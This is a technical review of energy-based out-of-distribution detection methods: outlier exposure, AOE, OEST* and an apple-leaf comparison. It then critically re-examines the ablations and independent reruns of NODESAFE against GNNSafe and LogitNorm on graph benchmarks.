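Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018. For each outlier, the loss is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the uniform distribution, −(1/C)·Σ_i log p_i, which is lowest when every class has probability 1/C. Since −E = m − (1/C)·Σ_i log p_i, we can rewrite this penalty as

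−(1/C)·Σ_i log p_i = −E − m

Outlier exposure therefore minimises the negative energy minus the mean logit. The table compares this loss with the outlier hinge for four logit vectors, with the hinge's ceiling set to 3.

| Outlier's logits | Negative energy | Uniform-prediction penalty | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0, 0) | 5.03 | 3.53 | 4.13 |
| (2, −2, −3, −3) | 2.03 | 3.53 | 0 |
| (7, 7, 7, 7) | 8.39 | 1.39 | 29.0 |
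| (−7, −7, −7, −7) | −5.61 | 1.39 | 0 |

The last two vectors both have the lowest possible uniform-prediction penalty, although their energies differ by 14. The uniform target requires the logits to be equal but leaves their common level free, so it does not remove logit shift. The hinge constrains energy but not the differences between logits, so it does not penalize (2, −2, −3, −3) despite a confidence of 0.969.

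The outlier hinge's gradient with respect to logit i is proportional to p_i, and the gradient of outlier exposure's uniform-prediction penalty is p_i − 1/C, which is p_i minus its average over the classes. Both losses therefore shrink the differences between an outlier's logits, but only the hinge also moves their mean. Because the penalty's gradient sums to zero over the classes, SGD with weight decay still drives the sum of the class weight vectors towards zero. The energy score may then work well on such a network because of the optimiser rather than the uniform target.

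Bitterwolf and colleagues also derived the ideal prediction under outlier exposure:

p_k = q·p(k | x, ID) + (1 − q)/C

The largest of these probabilities depends on whether the input resembles the ID data and whether its class is clear. This can help with unfamiliar inputs that the binary classifier misclassifies as ID, if the ordinary classifier gives no class a high probability, and may explain why outlier exposure did better on CIFAR-100. But it can also make the score useless for familiar inputs whose class is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins. The common side is the same in every country, so the right prediction for a photograph of it is uniform. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to make the same prediction for the chips as for the common side of the coins. A binary classifier could easily separate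 the two, and energy fine-tuning could do so by giving the coins a higher mean logit.

### Softer targets for outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that uniform targets are too strong. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but outlier exposure trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to give both classes the same probability. They call the resulting loss of information over-softening. A small gradient step of size η changes the difference between two logits from z_i − z_j to

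(z_i − z_j) − η(p_i − p_j)

The larger logit has the larger probability, so every difference shrinks.

This is correct, but it does not show that the shrinkage harms detection. Wan and colleagues measure separation as the average softmax confidence of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs. For fixed ID confidences, this difference is largest when every OOD input gets a uniform prediction, because its confidence is then 1/C, the lowest possible. Their main theorem gives only an upper bound on the separation, and the leading terms of that bound are also largest for uniform predictions. Any harm would have to be indirect, for example if forcing buses and trucks apart damaged the features the network uses for trucks.

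Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's prediction. It computes this target by dividing the outlier's logits by a learned temperature T between 1 and 10 and applying the softmax. For the logits (5, 1, 0, 0) and T = 2, the prediction is (0.969, 0.018, 0.007, 0.007) and the target is (0.77, 0.10, 0.06, 0.06). Another loss term pushes the softened prediction towards uniform. A prediction equals its softened copy only when all its probabilities are equal, so AOE still moves predictions towards uniform, mainly just more slowly. Like outlier exposure, it doesn't constrain the mean logit, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the target.

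The table shows FPR95 for ResNet-18 networks, using softmax confidence as the score. The outliers are Tiny ImageNet images for the two CIFAR datasets and images from the remaining 800 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-200. AOE learns the temperature together with the network's weights.

| Training data | Test sets | No outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.17 | 19.84 | 17.44 |
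| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.72 | 13.13 | 10.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.80 | 30.73 | 30.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.70 | 54.82 | 46.12 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.82 | 52.55 | 50.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.43 | 35.18 | 33.08 |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure cut FPR95 by 24 points on the near sets but only four on the far sets. One of the two near sets closely resembles the training outliers because it consists of other Tiny ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-200's far sets, outlier exposure barely changed FPR95, while LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, had a much lower FPR95 of 25.3%.

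AOE improved on outlier exposure in all six rows, but most gains were small, and the large gain on CIFAR-100's far sets has several explanations. Giving the outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about buses and trucks, lowered the figure for those sets from 54.82% to 50.19%, about half of AOE's improvement. With a WideResNet instead of a ResNet-18, AOE lowered it only from 36.30% to 35.04%. The larger gain of 9.11 points in the abstract comes from a second version of AOE that alternately updates the temperature and the weights.

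AOE also improves detection with the energy score. On CIFAR-100's far sets, FPR95 fell from 50.59% with outlier exposure to 41.10% with AOE. Energy worked slightly better than softmax confidence on both networks, even though neither loss controls the mean logit. Wan and colleagues trained with SGD and weight decay, which should have kept logit shifts small.

### Comparing energies in pairs

Some developers have no suitable outliers. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make substitutes by transforming ID images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or shuffling their patches. Their first method, OEST, applies the hinge loss with a floor of 25 and a ceiling of 7. Their second, OEST*, replaces both margins with an energy-barrier loss that compares one ID image with one transformed image:

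L = −log σ((s_ID − s_transformed)/β)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β = 10. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but without it training would push the scores in the wrong direction.) The loss is 0.51 when the original image scores 11 and the transformed image scores 7, and 0.91 when the scores are swapped. Adding 100 to every logit of both images changes neither value, so the loss doesn't constrain a constant shared by all inputs. The loss does change if a shift affects ID and transformed images differently.

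The loss uses energy differences because energy corresponds to the negative log density of the inputs only up to a normalising constant, which changes during fine-tuning but cancels in a difference. The loss also makes sense without this interpretation. It is lower when the ID image in a pair has the higher score, so it is closely related to AUROC, but smooth.

On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell from 48.24% with plain energy to 15.61% with OEST and 15.33% with OEST*, so changing the loss made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 56.26%, 49.78% and 39.25%. OEST* also used a learning rate ten times as high and a different loss weight, so the larger gap between OEST and OEST* can't be attributed to the new loss alone.

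The choice of outliers matters here too. For a small network trained on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), Wu, Ye and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.6% against the handwritten digits of MNIST. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 photographs raised the AUROC only to 91.4%, while fine-tuning on handwritten letters and digits from EMNIST raised it to 99.8%. OEST*, which uses transformed KMNIST images as outliers, reached 98.6%. Transformed images can also make detection worse. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, OEST* raised FPR95 against CIFAR-10 from 59.21% to 69.94%, although on a ResNet-50 it lowered FPR95 from 91.35% to 33.38%.

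### A test on apple leaves

Shah compared the methods on the apple-leaf disease classifier, using 1,600 images from ImageNet-O as outliers. These are photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The table shows FPR95 and balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
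| Energy, no outliers | 99.5 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 93.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 92.3 |
| Extra class for outliers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 94.4 |

Energy fine-tuning greatly outperformed outlier exposure on flowers, but accuracy was about one point lower. After fine-tuning, an example leaf had a negative energy of 9.4 and an example flower 1.4. With five classes, negative energy can be below log 5 = 1.61 only if the mean logit is negative, so this flower's logits were low on average as well as close together. Fine-tuning also changed the features, since a score based on the distance to the nearest training features improved from an AUROC of 81% to 98% on flowers, which a shift of the logits alone could not have caused.

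With a high learning rate and a heavily weighted outlier loss, outlier exposure pushed the network towards uniform predictions even on the leaves. Training with outlier exposure from scratch did not converge reliably on this dataset, so Shah fine-tuned an existing classifier at a low learning rate.

The extra class did best by far. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same images and also treated them as outliers. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, an extra class and energy fine-tuning would ideally rank inputs the same way, so the difference must come from how the networks were trained. One likely cause is that Shah trained the extra-class network from general ImageNet weights, whereas energy fine-tuning began with a network already specialised for leaves.

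## Which constraint produces the improvement

NODESAFE trains a graph network with two penalties. The bound term makes the lengths of the logit vectors more equal, and the uniformity term does the same for the logit sums. Yang and colleagues removed each term in turn to find out which one improves detection, and other researchers have since retrained the method.

### The ablation with a baseline added

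Yang and colleagues' ablation includes results for both terms together and each alone, but none for a network with neither. NODESAFE without its penalties is GNNSafe, so GNNSafe's results can fill this gap. The table shows FPR95 in per cent, with results on Cora averaged over the three kinds of synthetic OOD data.

| Dataset | Neither term | Uniformity term only | Bound term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
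| Cora | 47.63 | 77.55 | 32.07 | 26.04 |
| Twitch | 76.24 | 85.19 | 63.54 | 47.00 |
| Arxiv | 87.01 | 89.76 | 85.35 | 84.27 |
| Cora, trained with outliers | 38.44 | 50.21 | 26.43 | 20.20 |
| Twitch, trained with outliers | 33.57 | 57.49 | 16.44 | 3.43 |
| Arxiv, trained with outliers | 77.43 | 89.15 | 78.65 | 75.24 |

In all six rows, the uniformity term alone does worse than no constraint, by 30 points on Cora. Yang and colleagues understate this when they write only that it "does not significantly improve" detection.

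The effect of the uniformity term depends on whether the bound term is present. Without the bound term, it raises FPR95 by 29.9 points on Cora and 9.0 on Twitch. With the bound term, it lowers FPR95 by 6.0 points on Cora and 16.5 on Twitch. Each term's share of the improvement therefore depends on which is added first. If we add the bound term first, it accounts for 72% of the total reduction in FPR95 on Cora, 61% on Arxiv and 43% on Twitch. If we add the uniformity term first, detection gets worse, so the bound term accounts for more than 100% of the total reduction.

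The bound term is thus the only one that helps by itself, in five of the six rows. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that unbounded energy is the root cause of the scores' excessive variance. But the ablation measured detection, not variance, and the bound term also changes how the network learns to classify.

The first column's figures come from Wu and colleagues' original GNNSafe paper, not from the same experiment as the other three, so comparisons with it need some caution. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) retrained GNNSafe as a baseline for its own detector, TIDE, and reports an average FPR95 of 50.5% on Cora, 81.2% on Twitch and 87.9% on Arxiv. The uniformity term's harm on Cora is much larger than the difference between the two baselines. On Twitch, the harm shrinks from nine points to four when measured against the new baseline, and AUROC is almost the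 same with the uniformity term alone as with neither term (65.4% against 66.8%), so the term may have had no real effect there. On Arxiv, FPR95 barely changes, but AUROC drops from 71.1% to 61.5%.

### Why the uniformity term might do harm

Yang and colleagues suggest that logit shift is hard to control when the energy has no upper or lower limit. This could explain why the uniformity term doesn't help, since equal mean logits still leave the negative energy without an upper limit. It doesn't explain why adding the term makes detection worse than GNNSafe's, because GNNSafe's energy has no limits either.

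The uniformity term is unlikely to have caused such a large drop simply by equalising the mean logits and so removing useful evidence. If every node had the same mean logit, the energy would depend only on the class probabilities, but a score based on those probabilities can work quite well on these graphs. On Cora, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 82.6% without any score propagation, compared with 69.3% for the propagated energy of the network trained with the uniformity term alone.

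The sign of the term is a more plausible cause. The uniformity term divides the variance of the logit sums by their average, M_sum, which can be negative. Yang and colleagues treat this divisor as a fixed scaling factor that receives no gradient. Let d be the difference between a node's logit sum and the average over n nodes, and let λ be the weight of the term. A gradient step of size η, applied directly to the logits of a network with C classes, then gives

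d (new) = d·(1 − 2ηλC/(n·M_sum))

A small step brings every sum closer to the average if M_sum is positive, but if M_sum is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and each step pushes the sums further apart. The differences d add up to zero, so the step does not change M_sum and the term can't correct a negative value. The cross-entropy does not directly oppose this spread, but the bound term limits it indirectly.

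A negative average would explain why the uniformity term does harm when used alone and less harm when combined with the bound term, but not why the two terms together work better than the bound term alone. That result would require M_sum to be negative in one experiment and positive in the other, or some spread in the sums to be useful. Yang and colleagues do not report M_sum.

When the network also trains on outliers, the uniformity term may also conflict with the energy-margin loss. The energy-margin loss tends to lower the mean logit of outlier nodes, while the uniformity term as printed would pull the logit sums of outlier and in-distribution nodes back together. This could have contributed to the rise in FPR95 from 33.57% to 57.49% on Twitch.

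### Weights and timing

The harm could also come from giving the uniformity term too much weight. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether this term kept its default weight of 0.001 when they removed the bound term. In their combined loss, setting λ₁ = 1 removes the bound term but also raises the uniformity term's weight from 0.001 to 1. If they ran the ablation this way, it compared a very strong uniformity term with a bound term of ordinary strength.

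Tests on Twitch show that the weight matters. The tests used five values of λ₁ from 0.0001 to 1, and detection improved between 0.0001 and 0.01, with the best result at 0.001. For λ₂, which multiplies both penalties, the tests covered values from 0.01 to 100. Detection improved between 0.1 and 10 and was best at 1.

The penalties also worked better when they were introduced after the network could already classify well. When Yang and colleagues applied them from the beginning of training, detection did not improve and classification got worse. They attribute this to the chaotic logits of an untrained network.

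The division by M_sum suggests a more specific reason. Early in training, the logits can be small and their average sum close to zero. With a weight of 0.001 and an average sum of 0.01, the penalty multiplies the variance of the sums by 0.1. If the average sum then changes to −0.01, the multiplier becomes −0.1 and the penalty rewards variation. A later start would avoid this problem if the average sum has moved well away from zero by then.

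A developer must therefore choose two weights and a starting epoch. Yang and colleagues describe a grid search over the weights but do not say which data they used to compare the settings. If they used the OOD test nodes, the published results are too optimistic, because a developer would not have those nodes when tuning a detector for deployment. They avoided this problem when choosing which epoch's network to test by taking the one with the lowest classification loss on familiar validation nodes.

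### Retraining NODESAFE

Yang and colleagues give neither the number of training runs nor the variation between them. Wang and colleagues trained GNNSafe and NODESAFE with three random seeds, which determine choices such as the network's initial weights. They used the same kind of two-layer network and the same propagation settings. The table shows the change in FPR95, in points, from adding the penalties, so negative numbers are improvements. For PubMed, it averages only the results for structure manipulation and feature interpolation.

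| Dataset | Original | Rerun | Original, with outliers | Rerun, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −21.6 | −21.3 | −18.2 | +5.2 |
| Citeseer | −16.8 | −7.5 | −17.0 | +1.4 |
| PubMed | −16.4 | +12.5 | −10.9 | −14.7 |
| Twitch | −29.2 | −0.6 | −30.1 | +4.6 |
| Arxiv | −2.7 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −2.5 |

On Cora without outliers, the average improvement is almost identical to that in the original paper, but the individual results differ. NODESAFE's FPR95 was 38.06% for structure manipulation, with a standard deviation of 4.49 points, compared with 25.63% originally. For feature interpolation, it was 15.50%, compared with 23.08% originally. Both rerun results are still far below those of the rerun GNNSafe, which were 73.49% and 48.56%. For label leave-out, NODESAFE was worse than GNNSafe, at 34.14% compared with 29.55%.

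The reruns also covered the Amazon and co-author networks, which the original paper left out. GNNSafe's FPR95 was already low there, at 3.2% and 4.3%, and the penalties made no meaningful difference.

On Twitch without outliers, the large improvement disappeared. GNNSafe and NODESAFE had the same classification accuracy, 70.75% with a standard deviation of 0.69 points, and their AUROCs differed by less than half a point on each of the three OOD networks. This suggests that the penalties had very little effect on the trained networks, perhaps because the penalty weights were too small. But the training runs did differ, since NODESAFE converged in 1.4 seconds and GNNSafe in 3.6. NODESAFE also converged faster on the other four datasets for which Wang and colleagues list times, which supports the original claim of faster training.

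GNNSafe's own results also varied widely across the Twitch reruns. Its FPR95 on the Russian network averaged about 57%, with a standard deviation of 34 points, and its AUROC on the French network had a standard deviation of 29 points. A comparison based on one or a few runs could therefore show a large improvement or a large loss by chance. This is consistent with the original Twitch results, where NODESAFE was far better than GNNSafe on two networks and far worse on the third.

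### Runs that fail

On the citation networks, NODESAFE is often less stable than GNNSafe. Without outliers, its FPR95 for feature interpolation had a standard deviation of 34 points on Citeseer and 42 on PubMed, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 for GNNSafe. With outliers, its FPR95 for structure manipulation on Cora averaged 45.11%, compared with 23.34% in the original paper, and had a standard deviation of 32.56 points. Two runs at 26% and one at 83% would produce about this average and standard deviation. GNNSafe++ had a higher average, 56.81%, but a standard deviation of only 0.81 points.

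The clearest example is the French Twitch network. With outliers, NODESAFE's AUROC averaged 37.28% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 52.74 points. This is possible only if one run scored about 98% and the other two scored below 15%, so one run must have matched the original result of 97.94%. In the other two, the detector nearly always scored French users as more familiar than the German users it was trained on.

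These failures would be hard to notice before deployment. Classification accuracy on the German users was normal, at 70.07% with a standard deviation of 0.33 points, and average AUROC was above 95% on both the Spanish and Russian networks. A logit shift shared by the French users could reverse their ranking without changing any predicted class. Wang and colleagues do not report the logits, so this explanation is untested.

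On Cora, by contrast, classification also got worse. In the structure test with outliers, NODESAFE's accuracy averaged 67.7%, about ten points below GNNSafe++, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Here the penalties changed more than the overall level of the logits.

### How much weight the reruns deserve

Wang and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because NODESAFE is one of the baselines TIDE has to beat. They say the differences from the published results may come from the software, the datasets or unavailable hyperparameters. They tuned at least one of TIDE's loss weights separately for each dataset, and TIDE's result of 23.31% for structure manipulation on Cora is the best of the six settings they list for that weight. If they searched less thoroughly for NODESAFE's weights and starting epoch, that could explain much of its weaker performance.

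GNNSafe came much closer to its published results in the same reruns, within five points on all five datasets in the table above. Different software or data would probably have affected both methods, so NODESAFE's extra settings and instability are more likely causes of its larger discrepancy. On Cora, Yang and colleagues also tried four other kinds of network and found generally the same ranking of methods, so the original improvement there does not depend on one architecture.

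The reruns also support the suspicion that some of the original PubMed baselines are copying errors. The original paper reports identical figures for GNNSafe on Cora and PubMed under structure manipulation, but in the reruns its AUROC was 87.64% on Cora and 92.45% on PubMed, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 1.15 points.

Later papers that repeat NODESAFE's results may not add evidence. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares another detector with NODESAFE, but the NODESAFE results in its main table match the published ones to two decimal places, so they were probably copied. Xu and colleagues took their GNNSafe baselines from Wu and colleagues, although they retrained several other methods.

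*Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tests NODESAFE on a related task, in which the system must classify nodes from known classes and recognise nodes from unknown ones. NODESAFE's overall accuracy on Cora was 85.7%, against 78.2% for a graph convolutional network that rejects nodes below a confidence threshold. NODESAFE also did better on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles (70.0% against 57.7%), and on the citation network DBLP (74.8% against 66.3%), but worse on Citeseer (64.0% against 71.4%). Its overall accuracies all had standard deviations of two points or less, so the method can be stable. However, NODESAFE also propagates its scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

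### LogitNorm on the same graphs

LogitNorm is a second test of whether constraining logit lengths improves detection on graphs. Yang and colleagues trained GNNSafe with the LogitNorm loss, using the settings recommended for that method. The table compares this version with the original GNNSafe in the tests whose baselines are more reliable.

| Test | FPR95, GNNSafe | FPR95, with LogitNorm | AUROC, GNNSafe | AUROC, with LogitNorm |
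|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 73.15 | 61.04 | 87.52 | 88.33 |
| Cora, features | 38.92 | 38.44 | 93.44 | 93.26 |
| Cora, labels | 30.83 | 34.99 | 92.80 | 93.50 |
| Citeseer, structure | 74.72 | 76.35 | 79.79 | 84.67 |
| Citeseer, features | 68.83 | 72.35 | 83.46 | 88.11 |
| Citeseer, labels | 36.53 | 37.32 | 90.01 | 90.47 |
| Twitch | 76.24 | 94.12 | 66.82 | 57.50 |
| Arxiv | 87.01 | 85.93 | 71.06 | 71.50 |

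On the two citation networks, LogitNorm improved AUROC in five of the six tests but FPR95 in only two. It therefore tended to improve the overall ranking without raising the scores of the ID nodes that looked least familiar, which set the threshold for FPR95.

The poor result on Twitch comes mainly from the Russian network, where FPR95 rose from 43.95% to 92.11%. GNNSafe's performance on this network varied greatly between seeds in the reruns, so part of the difference may be due to chance. On the Spanish network, LogitNorm raised AUROC from 49.1% to 60.9%.

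LogitNorm also reduced classification accuracy on Arxiv from 53.39% to 46.34%, a much larger loss than in the image experiments, but accuracy on Cora rose from 75.8% to 80.0% in the structure test. Arxiv has 40 classes and Cora at most seven, so a temperature that suits one network may not suit the other.

To explain why LogitNorm helps less than NODESAFE, Yang and colleagues plot two-dimensional vectors for Cora nodes and point out that their lengths still vary. They get these vectors by splitting the last layer into two layers, one of which has only two outputs, and they plot those outputs instead of the seven class logits used to compute the energy. The lengths of the actual logit vectors could vary more or less than the plot suggests.

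### A length gap or equal lengths

LogitNorm and the bound term seem to have opposite requirements. In the image experiments, LogitNorm relied on unfamiliar inputs having shorter logit vectors than familiar ones. If the bound term made all logit vectors equally long, it would remove that difference.

We can reconcile the two by separating the variation within each group from the gap between the groups. The table shows three cases for a hypothetical detector that uses only the length of the logit vector as its score, assuming the lengths are normally distributed.

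| Effect of the penalty | ID lengths, mean and spread | OOD lengths, mean and spread | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 | 83% | 62% |
| Equalises ID lengths only | 10 ± 1 | 6 ± 3 | 90% | 22% |
| Equalises all lengths | 10 ± 1 | 9 ± 1 | 76% | 74% |

In the second case, the gap stays the same but fewer ID inputs have unusually low scores. The threshold can therefore be higher, and FPR95 falls much more than AUROC rises. The bound term alone had a similar effect on Cora, where it lowered FPR95 by 15.6 points and raised AUROC by only 1.3. In the third case, the penalty's effect carries over to unfamiliar inputs, and detection becomes worse than with no penalty.

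Without outliers, NODESAFE computes the bound term only on ID nodes, so either case is possible, depending on how the network treats nodes it has not seen. Because a graph network mixes neighbours' features, an OOD node with many ID neighbours may have a logit vector of similar length to theirs. This would fit the small improvements in label leave-out and on Arxiv.

Wei and colleagues' logit penalty illustrates the risk in the third case. It shortened the logit vectors of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by nearly the same factor, and detection got worse. The bound term acts on the variance of the vectors' length rather than on the length itself, but like the penalty, it doesn't directly require familiar inputs to have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones.

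With outliers, the conflict with LogitNorm is sharper because the bound term covers both groups together. Detection can still be good when the groups have equal logit lengths, provided their mean logits differ. On Twitch, which has two classes, the logits (5, 0) and (−3.54, −3.54) both have a length of 5, but their negative energies are 5.01 and −2.84. The energy-margin loss can therefore separate the groups by making both of an outlier's logits negative. Because this requires different logit sums (here 5 and −7.07), it works if the uniformity term treats each group separately, but not if the term pulls both groups towards the same sum.

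### The missing measurements

The most basic missing experiment is an ablation of all four combinations of the bound and uniformity terms, run with the same code and seeds. Three seeds are too few on Twitch, where GNNSafe's standard deviation is more than 30 points on one network. The uniformity term should have the same weight whether or not the bound term is present. Dividing by the average length instead of the average sum would test whether the sign and the small divisor cause the harm.

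To tell which of the two quantities matters, researchers would need more than detection results. They would also need the lengths and mean logits of ID and OOD nodes, measured separately and before propagation. If the bound term works as in the second case above, the spread of ID lengths should shrink while the gap to the OOD nodes remains. If the uniformity term works as intended, the mean logits of ID nodes should vary less. These measurements would also help settle whether logit shift is noise or useful evidence on a given graph.

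Wang and colleagues report the effect of propagation for a different training loss, based on the information bottleneck. This loss discourages a network from keeping information about its input that does not help predict the class. On Cora, it reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 65.2% to 46.3% before propagation and from 50.5% to 22.2% after it, so much of the improvement was already present in the initial scores. No such comparison exists for NODESAFE.

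The information-bottleneck loss doesn't penalise logit lengths or sums, yet it also lowered FPR95 more than NODESAFE did in the same reruns. On PubMed, its average FPR95 was 16.9%, against 37.7% for GNNSafe and 50.2% for NODESAFE. Large improvements are possible without either of NODESAFE's constraints. However, the loss penalises large values in the network's internal representation and adds random noise to it, so it may limit the logits indirectly. Comparing the logit lengths of networks trained with each loss would show whether it does.

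LogitNorm has not been tested on these graphs with the energy score at a lower temperature, which Wei and colleagues needed for their image results. That test would show whether LogitNorm fails to produce a gap in logit length between familiar and unfamiliar nodes, or produces one that the ordinary energy score fails to detect.
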